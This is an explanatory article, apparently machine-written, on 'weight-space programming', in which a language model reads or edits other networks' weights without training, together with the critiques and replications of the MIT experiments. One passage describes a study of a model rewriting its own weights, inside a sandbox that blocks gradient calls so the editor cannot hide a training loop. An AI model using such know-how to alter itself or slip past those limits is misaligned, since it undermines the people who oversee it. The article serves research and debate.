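# Weight-space programming: the proposal that language models should edit neural network weights directly

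## How networks get their weights, and what was proposed in November 2026

Weight-space programming is a proposed way of building and repairing neural networks in which a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, works directly on another network's weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. The language model reasons about what those numbers compute, or should compute, and then changes them or writes new ones without a training loop. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the term on 2 November 2026. Nearly every neural network now in use got its weights by gradient descent instead.

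### Weights and the forward pass

A network with two weights is enough to show the parts. It takes a single number x as input. The first layer multiplies x by a weight w₁ and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The second layer multiplies what is left, h, by a weight w₂, and the product is the output y:

h = max(0, w₁ × x)

y = w₂ × h

If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3, an input of 2 gives h = 1 and y = 3. Running a network on inputs to get outputs is called a forward pass. (The MIT experiments limit the number of forward passes, but one counted pass may cover hundreds of examples.) Without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the two layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication, and adding more layers would not help.

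Even here, a weight means little by itself. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 1.5 gives exactly the same outputs as before, so a reader can't interpret the value 0.5 without knowing what the second layer does with the result. Weights are far harder to interpret in larger networks, where each layer has many units and each unit usually has a weight for every number that reaches it. The weights of a layer form a matrix. In the MIT experiments, the networks that play simple video games have about 17,000 to 20,000 weights, and one that plays the board game Go on a small board has about 1.5 million. The largest network in those experiments, a small language model called Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 800 million.

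Language models like Qwen use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then does two things. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a much wider version of the two-layer network above, processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, writes the MLP's contribution as

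x ← x + Wh

where x is now the residual stream at one token, h holds the MLP's hidden values and W is its last weight matrix. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, x has 1,024 numbers and h has 3,584, so this one matrix in one layer contains about 3.7 million weights. Each column of W is a fixed vector, and the hidden values determine how much of each column the layer adds. A vector in this internal space is a direction, and some directions correspond to behaviour that a person would recognise. Barry describes one along which Qwen's residual stream shifts when the model starts repeating itself. A change to a few columns of W can therefore alter what the model does on every text that activates them.

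### Gradient descent

Suppose that the right output for an input of 2 is 5, and the small network gives 3. A common measure of the error is the squared difference, here (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which this error changes as the weight increases. Gradient descent then applies one rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

For w₂ the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) × h, which is −4. For w₁ it is 2 × (3 − 5) × w₂ × x, which is −24. Both are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error, and at this point w₁ has six times the effect of w₂. With a learning rate of 0.01 the step is:

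new w₁ = 0.5 − 0.01 × (−24) = 0.74

new w₂ = 3 − 0.01 × (−4) = 3.04

A second forward pass gives an output of about 4.5, so the error has fallen from 4 to 0.25. Training repeats this step many times over many examples. Software can compute the gradients for all the weights in a single backward pass, which is why the method still works with billions of weights. Training requires examples and a measure of error, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what a weight such as w₁ does.

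The learning rate matters a good deal. At 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same step would move the weights to 2.9 and 3.4 and the output to 19.7, and the error would rise from 4 to about 217. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and that training does not adjust. The number of layers and the number of examples in each step are also hyperparameters. Finding good values, which practitioners call tuning, usually takes trial runs.

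An optimizer is the fixed rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The rule above is the simplest. Adam, a long-standing default, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole weight matrix at a time and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions. Both are short formulas, and engineers use the same formula whether they are training a network to translate Japanese or to steer a car.

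In games and control problems, there is often no right answer to compare the network's output with, only a reward for doing well. The trained baselines in the MIT paper used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method. The network acts, and PPO then uses gradients to make actions that earned more reward than expected more likely. PPO also limits how much one update can change the network's behaviour, which keeps training stable.

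### Who sets what

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a study that applies the MIT idea to steering a farm tractor, describes how networks are usually built. An engineer chooses the architecture, the data or the reward, and the loss (the measure of error), and a numerical optimizer then tunes every weight. The resulting controller may work well, but nobody can explain why any one weight has its value, and adapting the controller to a new machine means retraining it. Han, Wang and colleagues likewise observe in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) that researchers typically regard weights as the end product of training and focus on data, features and architectures.

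AI agents have recently taken over much of the engineers' work. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, credits Claude with more than 90% of its new code. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model used in the MIT experiments, in September 2026 and described it as an automated AI research intern, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But according to APPSO's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on the MIT work, the common view was that language models could write training code, adjust hyperparameters or even design a whole training procedure, while optimization algorithms continued to update the weights.

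### The MIT post

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) notes at the outset that a forward pass does not depend on where the weights came from. Someone who knew that the two-weight network should multiply positive inputs by two and a half could set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5 without using gradients or training examples. For an input of 2, the network would output exactly 5. This requires knowing the rule and how the weights combine to produce it, which is easy with two weights. Until recently, most people would have assumed that a network with twenty thousand weights could only get them through training.

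*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), reported that a language model can now read and write the weights of some small networks directly. Its central claim is that the strongest language models are good at "natively reading and writing neural network weights", and better at it than one would expect of humans or conventional algorithms. In one experiment, the language model Astra received 17,253 weights as plain text, with no tools, and correctly identified the game the network played as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In another, it started from weights that were all zero and wrote small game-playing networks that outscored networks trained with PPO for 100 million steps. It also repaired a failing controller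 for a simulated car by changing 3.5% of the weights. The result that drew the most attention was an edit to 0.016% of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself.

The authors never let Astra write a training loop, but other conditions varied. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, an article for the technology site VentureBeat, notes that Astra sometimes had only the weights as text and sometimes a Python environment for inspecting larger networks. The authors also released their logs, including every prompt, every reply and all the code Astra ran, so several outsiders were able to start checking the results at once.

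At the end of the post's summary, Takehi and colleagues argue that for the whole history of deep learning, people have put their "simplistic inductive biases" into "tiny symbolic optimizers like Adam or Muon". An inductive bias is a built-in assumption about what a good solution looks like. In the worked example above, gradient descent moved w₁ further than w₂ only because the error was steeper in that direction, and no description of the task could have influenced the step. A language model can take such a description into account, so Takehi and colleagues expect language models to take over the optimizer's job before long and set weights by working out what each part of a network should do.

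That forecast goes well beyond the experiments. The largest network that Astra edited has 800 million weights, of which it changed about 131,000, whereas the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Franzen adds that the researchers have not shown direct edits to be consistently faster, cheaper or more effective than conventional training, and that Astra relied on abilities it had acquired through its own training. The experiments therefore start from a very expensive product of gradient descent, the method that direct editing is supposed to replace. This does not refute the forecast, since one trained model could go on to write many others.

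### The reaction during November 2026

The first responses appeared on the day of publication. Franzen collected several, including ones from Chandan Singh, a researcher at Voyage AI, and Maxime Fournes, who heads the advocacy group Pause AI. Singh was optimistic, while Fournes warned that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress.

Criticism of the methods followed on 3 November. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objected that the post conflates reading raw numbers with writing Python to analyse a model. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argued that a competent human researcher could have done all of the work and that ordinary training remains the best way to update weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026)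 agreed that the two techniques should be treated separately, and showed that a model small enough to run on a laptop could also name some of the games.

On 5 November, in *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reviewed the eight experiments one by one and found that the repairs were well measured, but that the reading results each depended on three or four correct answers. Four days later, Barry argued that a linear program, a standard optimization technique that needs no language model, could replace most of Astra's search for the Qwen edit. On 18 November, in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) compared the networks that language models write with the hand-crafted image classifiers of the 1990s.

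Research papers came out alongside these posts. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, reproduced the main reading and writing results. It concluded that they amount to compiling hand-designed programs and reading the layout of a network's first layer. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about writing, using unpublished games. The sceptical *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) attributed the reading results to "local arithmetic plus priors", while *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for the skill, judged it real but at an early stage.

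Other papers applied the method to new problems. The tractor study used it for a physical machine, and *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* tested whether a language model could take a table of data and directly write the weights of a network that predicts one of the columns. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) had a language model write the entries of an associative memory, which looks up stored pairs of concepts. In Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, a program written by a language model set 97% of a new model's stored weights, and gradient descent trained the rest. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) applied the method to the editing model itself.

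## What counts as weight-space programming

Near the end of their summary, Takehi and colleagues define weight-space programming by what Astra did. Astra worked out by reasoning what each part of a network does or should do, and set the weights to match, without a training loop. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* restates this definition and adds that a specification in ordinary language replaces the optimizer.

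Under this definition, the editor must be a language model, it must reason about what the weights do, and it may not train the network. The definition does not limit the use of code, the data the model may look at or the number of times it may run the network. Taken literally, it covers only changes to weights, but in four of the eight MIT experiments Astra's task is to identify something without changing anything. Later papers still count reading weights as weight-space programming. *WeightBench*, for instance, divides its 42 tasks into reading, fixing and writing weights, and adds two tracks of its own, for recognising impossible edits and for compressing a network without data.

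### Weights as text and weights through Python

Astra did three different kinds of work under the name "weight-space programming". It read weights as text, wrote weights as text, and wrote Python code that inspected or changed weights.

When Astra read weights as text, the prompt contained every number in the network. According to the prompt Willison reproduces from the game experiment, the model had "no code execution, no calculator, nothing to run" and had to answer in a single response. It therefore had to do any arithmetic on the network's roughly 17,000 decimals in its own reasoning. Willison checked the prompts for the four games and found them identical apart from the weights.

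The same restriction applies to writing weights as text. The model has to put the numbers in its reply and cannot try them out first. For the small arcade games, Astra had no existing values to read, because all 20,486 weights started at zero. It worked from a description of the game and its source code. Repairing the simulated car's controller involved both reading and writing. Astra received about 172,000 weights and a recording of one failed attempt, and it replied with new values for about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%).

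With Python, Astra works in a programming session where the weights are already loaded as arrays. It writes some code, reads the output, and writes more. It doesn't need to look at individual weights, and it could not have looked at all of Qwen3.5-0.8B's, which would fill a prompt of 800 million tokens even at one token per weight. The edit to Qwen changed 131,072 weights, in 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers. Barry shows that one short formula produced all the new values. Astra chose the formula and the columns and left the arithmetic to the computer.

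A model may be allowed to run code without being allowed to run the network it is editing. In the experiment on small character-level transformers, Astra could analyse the weights in Python but could not feed the network any text. In the Qwen experiment, it could run up to 50 forward passes, which was enough to get thousands of answers to practice problems.

The table lists the conditions, which Honnibal and Maier compiled from the post and its logs. In the table, a diffusion network is one that generates images by gradually removing noise, and a sycophantic model is one that agrees with its user too readily.

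| No. | Task | Network size (weights) | Tools allowed | Forward passes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the game that a trained network plays | 17,000 | None; weights as text | None |
| 2 | Name the shape that a diffusion network draws | 24,000 | None; weights as text | None |
| 3 | Name the language a character-level transformer learned, and find the attention units that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Python | None |
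| 4 | Repair a controller that cannot get a simulated car over an obstacle | 172,000 | None; weights as text, plus one recorded failure | None |
| 5 | Write networks for three small arcade games | 20,000 | None; one reply | None |
| 6 | Write a network that plays Go on a 9×9 board | 1.5 million | Python | 0 to 50 |
| 7 | Tell which of two versions of Gemma 3 is sycophantic | 270 million | Python | None at first; then up to 16 texts, with only attention patterns visible |
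| 8 | Improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B and, as a comparison, of Gemma 3 | 800 million; 270 million | Python | Up to 50 |

### Honnibal's objection

Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, compares the post to a magician repeating what looks like the same trick with a different method each time. Each performance seems to rule out the audience's explanation for the previous one. In the same way, a reader who has just learned that Astra identified a game from raw numbers, with no tools, will assume that it also repaired Qwen from raw numbers. Honnibal points out that only experiments 1, 2 and 4 involve looking at raw weights, all in networks of 172,000 weights or fewer, and that every experiment on a real language model uses Python.

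Honnibal's complaint is about the evidence as well as the wording. A single technique that could both write a small network from scratch and improve a large existing one would suggest a deep grasp of how weights work, but two separate techniques that each succeed in their own setting do not support that conclusion. He thinks the Qwen repair shows that Astra can plan and carry out what a machine learning engineer does, since engineers often write code to analyse or modify weights. He doesn't dismiss this, and says that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all the tasks, but he would have put the two kinds of experiment in separate papers.

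The post's caption to the Breakout example says that Astra read the weights "with no tools", but for the experiments as a group the post claims only that Astra wrote no training loops. According to Maier, an audit of all 1,125 of the model's turns confirmed that it never had tools beyond those each experiment allowed. Franzen reported on the day of publication, citing the project's own documentation, that the strongest Qwen attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage.

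The summary introduces the games with the words "just by looking at the raw weights", moves on to Qwen with "Likewise", and describes the repair as "natively editing" the weights. It mentions neither Python nor the 50 forward passes. The lead author's announcement on X drew nearly 10 million views, so far more people probably saw the claim in this short form than opened the logs. Honnibal's objection is valid as a criticism of the summary, but it does not show that the authors concealed anything.

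Honnibal also overstates his case when he writes that the experiments on improving game-playing networks relied on Python as well. By his own table, this is true only of Go. The arcade networks and the car repair involved no code. The car repair matters most here because Astra read a trained network as raw numbers and repaired it by writing new ones. The post has no example of this in a language model.

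### Fine-tuning and factual editing

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. LoRA, a popular version that uses fewer resources, leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Direct editing can start from the same examples as fine-tuning. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four frontier models examples of six tasks and asked them to edit weaker models to perform the tasks without examples in the prompt. In most runs the editor measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's residual stream at the last token of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights. Fine-tuning would have adjusted the weights to reduce the error on the same examples, without measuring the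 shift.

Factual editing is a closer relative, and an older one. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. Suppose that the model is to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Meng and colleagues treated the last weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory for pairs of vectors. When the model reaches the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the MLP's hidden values form a vector k\*, the key. The matrix turns the key into a value, Wk\*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME first looks for a new value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Rome". It finds v\* by gradient descent on that one vector, with all the weights held fixed. Then it changes the matrix in one step:

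W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the value it produces now. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*, so the edited layer gives the new value for the Eiffel Tower. Including the matrix C, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, keeps the layer's output for those keys as close as possible to what it was. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the formula becomes W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ. Any hidden vector at right angles to k\* then produces the same output as before.

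The term that ROME adds to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Astra's change to each of the two Qwen layers is also rank one, as Barry points out, so the form of the edit was not new in 2026. The two methods differ in how the vectors are found. Meng and colleagues devised a procedure that a computer can apply mechanically to any fact of the right kind. Astra had to find out what was going wrong in Qwen, and it wasn't told which direction or layers to use. A language model that simply ran ROME would also be relying on gradients, because ROME uses them to compute v\*.

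Direct edits to small Qwen models also have a precedent. A post called *Tensor Slayer* described an attempt at them in November 2025, a year before the MIT authors introduced their term. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix.)

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model is running. The weights stay as they are, so steering appears to be clearly different from editing. The difference is smaller than it looks, however. Suppose that an edit adds the rank-one matrix uvᵀ to W, where u is a direction in the residual stream and v holds one number for each hidden value. For hidden values h, the edited layer produces

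(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

This is the old output plus a multiple of u that depends on h. An engineer could get the same result by leaving W unchanged and adding (v · h)u at run time.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue from this equivalence that the Qwen repair is "not 'native weight editing' but activation steering", combined with a clever use of synthetic data. In their view, Astra followed a standard recipe from the steering literature, as a capable researcher would. The algebra is right, and it counts against any claim that Astra found a new kind of intervention. But it does not exclude the repair from the MIT definition, which concerns how a change to the weights comes about, not whether another intervention would have the same effect. A weight edit also differs from steering in practice, because it becomes part of the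 model and whoever runs the model needs no extra code.

### Networks trained to generate weights

Researchers have been training networks to produce other networks' weights for more than thirty years. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* traces the idea to the fast weight programmers that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1992, in which gradient descent trains a slow network to output the weights of a second, fast one. A 2016 paper called networks of this kind hypernetworks. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, describe weights as a "program modality". Their example is addition modulo a prime number p, where 5 + 4 gives 2 if p is 7. The user supplies p, and a trained network outputs the weights of a smaller network meant to add modulo p. During training, the error passes back through the smaller network to the network that generated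 it.

*NeuroGen* (2025) comes closer to the MIT experiments, because its generator is itself a language model and works from a description of the data, the task and the architecture. But its designers first train the language model on checkpoints, the saved weights of existing networks. Han and colleagues survey this whole field under the name weight-space learning, which is easy to confuse with weight-space programming. Systems in this field typically learn regularities from large numbers of trained networks. Astra, by contrast, was an ordinary commercial model, and Goworek and colleagues suspect that it became able to work with weights as a side effect of training for other things, such as coding.

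*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cites Weight Oracles, language models fine-tuned to read raw weights. They use code for some of the calculation and have simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. The paper argues that a specialist model's success is little evidence of whether a general-purpose model can reason about weights without preparation.

### Hard cases

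The two-weight network from the previous section is useful for testing the definition. Fix w₁ at 1, so that the hidden value h equals any positive input, and suppose there are two examples: an input of 2 should give 5, and an input of 4 should give 10. If t stands for the right output, the value of w₂ with the smallest squared error is

w₂ = (sum of h × t) / (sum of h²) = (2 × 5 + 4 × 10) / (2² + 4²) = 50 / 20 = 2.5

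This is the same value that direct writing gave in the previous section, and gradient descent would have approached it in small steps. Weight-space programming is therefore a category of methods, and inspecting a network's weights alone cannot show whether one of those methods produced them.

A script that solves for weights with a formula like this one contains no training loop, so the definition does not rule it out. Excluding it because the examples, rather than reasoning, seem to have determined the answer would also exclude the best-known result in the MIT post, since a formula filled in the 131,072 new values in Qwen too. The sensible reading is that the script counts if a language model worked out what that part of the network should do and what to solve for. Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, and the version in which a simple repetition detector supplies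 the direction does not count, because no language model takes part. The program behind Kim's model is a borderline case because a language model wrote it, but it fills the weights with statistics from a body of text.

An edit chosen by a person is not weight-space programming, even if it is identical to one that Astra would make. Goedecke describes how he would have tackled Qwen's reasoning loops. He would write some texts that loop and some that do not, compare their effects on the residual stream, find the weights that contribute most to the difference and trim them. Astra took essentially the same steps, but if Goedecke had carried them out himself, the result would count only as a direct edit. The term therefore depends on who chooses the edit, which is reasonable for studying what language models can do, but less so for studying a new way of changing networks. In practice, people and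 models often share the work. The prompt for the Qwen experiment mentioned looping as a possible problem, as Wang and colleagues observe, although it did not suggest a remedy.

The proposal explicitly excludes a language model that writes a training loop, because gradient descent then sets the weights and the language model has only automated the engineer's work. The boundary is harder to draw for training methods that don't use gradients. MeZO, for example, trains a model using only forward passes. It nudges the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the errors, and moves them towards whichever gave the lower error. This is still training, and a language model that ran it would not be reasoning about what any weight does. Yet Astra also tried several strengths for its Qwen edit, measured each on practice problems and kept one that worked well. Astra had a reason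 for each candidate and tried a few dozen at most, whereas MeZO tries thousands at random. This is a difference of degree, and a larger budget of forward passes would narrow it.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* deals with this problem by restricting the session. The model is limited to 20 forward passes and 200 code runs. Its Python session blocks any call that computes gradients or runs an optimizer, and it cannot load a model, so the editor cannot hide a training loop in its code. The session also blocks edits that merely rescale a whole tensor, because these would act much like a change in how randomly the model picks its words. These rules are much more exact than the MIT definition. However, the paper describes every new value as written by the model's own reasoning, even though the session includes a ready-made function that weakens a chosen direction throughout a matrix.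 That function computes the new values after the model picks the direction and strength.

### The word "natively"

Most of the dispute is over the word "native". Honnibal takes native reading and writing to mean that the numbers go into the prompt and come out in the reply, with nothing in between. Takehi and colleagues evidently mean something broader, since they apply the word to an edit that Astra made with Python. For them, an edit seems to be native when the language model, rather than an optimizer, decides on the change. Takehi's comparison, which Franzen quotes, is with "readable, editable code", and programmers who use search tools and debuggers are still considered to be editing their code.

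The broader meaning of "natively", which allows tools, is coherent, but it fits badly with the paper's other claim, that Astra reads and writes weights better than one would expect of humans. People cannot read 17,000 decimals without a calculator, but many analyse matrices in Python for a living. If "natively" means without tools, it applies to experiments 1, 2, 4 and 5, whose largest network has 172,000 weights. The Qwen repair is native only in the broader sense, in which a human researcher using Python can also edit weights natively.

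## Reading: telling what a network does from its weights

Takehi and colleagues say language models can read and write weights at a level "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They test the claim about reading in four experiments.

### From 17,253 numbers to Breakout

In the first experiment, Takehi and colleagues used PPO to train four networks, one each on Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Astra received one network's weights per prompt and had to name the game. Kundu notes in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of the MIT work using Claude Opus 5.5, that Astra had no list of candidates. Astra named all four games correctly and reported 99% confidence for Breakout.

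Astra did know what the inputs stood for. Each game takes place on a grid of 10 × 10 cells, and the network receives five numbers, or channels, for each cell. Every channel tracks one kind of thing and has a label. Maier lists labels for the agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. That makes 500 inputs. With two hidden layers of 32 units and five outputs, the total is

500 × 32 + 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 + 32 × 5 + 5 = 17,253

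The terms without a multiplication sign are biases, constants that the units add to their sums. Of the weights, 16,000 (93%) connect the inputs to the first hidden layer.

Those connections were enough to identify Breakout. The prompt lists each input's 32 weights on a separate line, so a line's position shows which square of the board the input comes from. Counting from zero, the agent's channel at row r and column c is input 5 × (10r + c). In the Breakout network, the large weights in the agent's channel are along the bottom row. An agent that moves left and right along the bottom row is probably a paddle, which suggests Breakout, because in Pong the paddle moves up and down at the side.

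Gradient descent explains why large weights mark the places where the paddle has been. The gradient for a first-layer weight is a multiple of its input, as it was for w₁ in the two-weight network. The agent's channel is zero wherever the paddle is absent, so the weights for cells it never visits receive no updates and keep their small starting values. After training, the first layer contains a rough map of where each kind of object has appeared.

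### Goedecke's heatmap

Goedecke drew this map with three lines of Python. For each input i, his code computes the length of the list of 32 weights,

nᵢ = √(wᵢ₁² + wᵢ₂² + … + wᵢ₃₂²)

and arranges the 500 results as five pictures of 10 × 10 cells, one per channel. In the Breakout pictures the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and in the Pac-Man pictures the moving objects trace out the maze. Goedecke thinks that anyone who saw the pictures without their titles could name at least three of the four games. He concludes that a smart human researcher could do what Astra did, since the labelled channels and the grid give most of the answer away.

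A Hacker News commenter disagreed that the heatmaps were so obvious. Goedecke put this down to unfamiliarity with the toy games that reinforcement learning researchers use. His own readers couldn't judge fairly, because they saw the heatmaps with the names attached. An easy test would be to show the heatmaps without names to people who don't know which games to expect.

Goedecke grants that Astra found the pattern without running any code, but he calls this superhuman mental mathematics, not superhuman AI research. The distinction is fair. Squaring 16,000 decimals by hand at five seconds each would take 22 hours, although a patient person could save time by scanning for lines with large numbers. Once the map exists, anyone with some knowledge of old video games could recognize the line at the bottom as a paddle and the game as Breakout. The comparison with humans therefore holds for people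 without a computer, but no researcher would attempt the task without one. The heatmap script is a conventional algorithm, and it recovers everything except the name.

Astra can also interpret long lists of numbers that aren't weights. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved a picture of a playing card as plain text, with 45,000 colour values in a row and nothing to indicate the image's width. Astra read the file without using any other tool and guessed the jack of spades. It did so again when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94. They investigated this because Astra had drawn a diagram of the Pac-Man maze from that network's weights. The card result makes that diagram less surprising, since the layout of the weights was known.

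### Games without a familiar board

Goworek and colleagues showed the same four networks to Astra and Opus 5.5 three times each, and both models were right 12 times out of 12, which rules out luck as an explanation for the four correct names. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models fell to chance, so the answers came from the weights. But shuffling destroys the map in the first layer along with all other structure, so this test cannot show whether the models used anything beyond the map.

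Goworek and colleagues got closer to an answer by inventing three games and training networks to play them. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what. It often named a familiar game whose mechanics did not fit.

Kundu instead tested networks whose input was not a board. The four networks played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, where neighbouring bytes need not be related, and all four had the same 18 actions. Opus 5.5 still named three of the four games, and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. The model therefore does not need a picture of the board. However, researchers have published lists of which byte stores each object's position in each game, and a model that remembers those lists can recognise a game by the bytes its network relies on, which would be another way of reading the input layer.

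Kundu also tested Opus 5.5 on networks for standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, padded with extra inputs and outputs so that they all had the same shape. In 47 of 56 runs, Opus 5.5 named the well-known benchmark that matched that shape. It seems to have relied more on the dimensions of the matrices than on the numbers in them.

### Qwen on a laptop

Willison ran the MIT prompts on his laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that takes up 17 GB. It named Pac-Man after 46 minutes and 43,506 tokens of reasoning (72% stated confidence), Breakout after 52 minutes (88%) and Pong after 65 minutes (75%). It was still working on Freeway when he published. In a fragment of the reasoning that Willison reproduces, Qwen converts line numbers to board positions, as described above. It looks for large agent weights near row 8, column 7, and arrives at input 435, which is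 5 × (10 × 8 + 7).

Three correct answers from one attempt each say little about reliability, and Goworek and colleagues later measured it. Over 33 runs per game, the same model was right in 50 of 132 runs, or 38%, against 17 of 116 (15%) with shuffled weights. It got Breakout right 15 times, Pac-Man 14 times and Pong 9 times. At those rates, the probability of naming all three in one attempt each is

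15/33 × 14/33 × 9/33 ≈ 0.05

Willison was probably lucky, unless his settings suited the model better. The gap between 38% and 15% still shows that Qwen was getting some information from the weights.

Some other models did better than Qwen, and some did worse. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a much larger open-weight model, was right 11 times out of 12, and its one mistake was confusing Pac-Man with Sokoban, another game set in a maze. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well on shuffled weights as on real ones. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 reading tasks right. The ability to read these networks is therefore recent, and the strongest models are much more reliable at it, but it is not limited to Astra or the leading American laboratories.

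### Shapes in a diffusion model

In the second experiment, Astra received the 23,824 weights of each of three small diffusion networks and had to say what each one draws. It correctly answered circles, squares and triangles. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times per network. Astra was right in all nine cases and Opus 5.5 in eight.

The clue here is in the last layer. As Maier points out, this layer connects hidden units to pixels, so the weights leaving each hidden unit are already close to a picture. Astra found a pattern in the weights that was good enough to identify the shape, but it got the output wrong, drawing all three shapes as outlines when the networks generate filled ones.

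When Kundu trained his own diffusion networks on the same three shapes, Opus 5.5 answered "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 runs. People very often train small networks that generate small images on handwritten digits, so a model that guessed without looking at the weights would likely give this answer.

### Languages and copying heads

In the third experiment, Takehi and colleagues trained three character-level transformers, one on Python code, one on English and one on romaji (Japanese in Latin letters). They gave Astra only the four middle blocks of each, without the matrices that turn characters into vectors and vectors back into characters. Astra had to use Python, without running the network, to name the language and list the copying heads, the attention units that reproduce earlier text.

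Honnibal counts the language result as 3 of 3 and Maier as 6 of 6. Both are correct, because Astra made two attempts at each of three models. The lower count better reflects the amount of evidence, since two attempts at the same weights are likely to agree. Astra's stated confidence was only moderate, between 0.48 and 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess among three languages. Kundu's repeat with Opus 5.5 suggests that even this limited ability may not carry over to other models and networks. Opus answered "English" in all 15 runs, which is right for one network in three.

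A transformer can copy from earlier text by using two heads in sequence. Suppose a text contains "sakura" and later "sak", and the transformer has to continue with "u". A head in an early layer adds to each position information about the letter before it. At the second "k", a head in a later layer then attends to the first "u", because the letter before it was "k", and copies it.

This arrangement is visible in the weights. Each head has one pair of matrices that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes into the residual stream. Multiplying the early head's writing matrices by the later head's attention matrices shows, without running the network, whether the later head responds to what the early one writes. Astra's lists matched the heads that Takehi and colleagues had measured in all three models, with no false positives. In Kundu's replication, Opus 5.5 included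 the measured copying head in all 15 runs.

This is the best of the reading results. The answer describes a mechanism, the researchers could check it against measurements, and it can't be guessed from the size of a matrix or a picture of a board. But it only weakly supports the claim about humans. Takehi and colleagues did not tell Astra about the technique, but Elhage and other interpretability researchers had published it years before, so Astra's achievement was to recall the right method and apply it correctly.

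### The sycophantic model and the odds of guessing

In the seventh experiment, Astra compared two versions of Gemma 3 270M, one fine-tuned to be honest and the other to be sycophantic, and had to pick out the sycophantic one. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. Once Takehi and colleagues let it see the models' attention patterns on texts Astra wrote, it chose correctly for all three pairs.

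Maier objects that guessing could easily produce that score. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would be right three times with probability

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 = 12.5%

Researchers usually require a probability below 5% that a result arose by chance, which with binary choices takes at least five correct answers in a row (1/32, or about 3%). Because Astra had two versions of the task to succeed at, success by chance is a little more likely than Maier says. Random guessing would get a perfect score on the four attempts, the three pairs or both with probability 1 − (15/16 × 7/8) = 23/128, about 18%.

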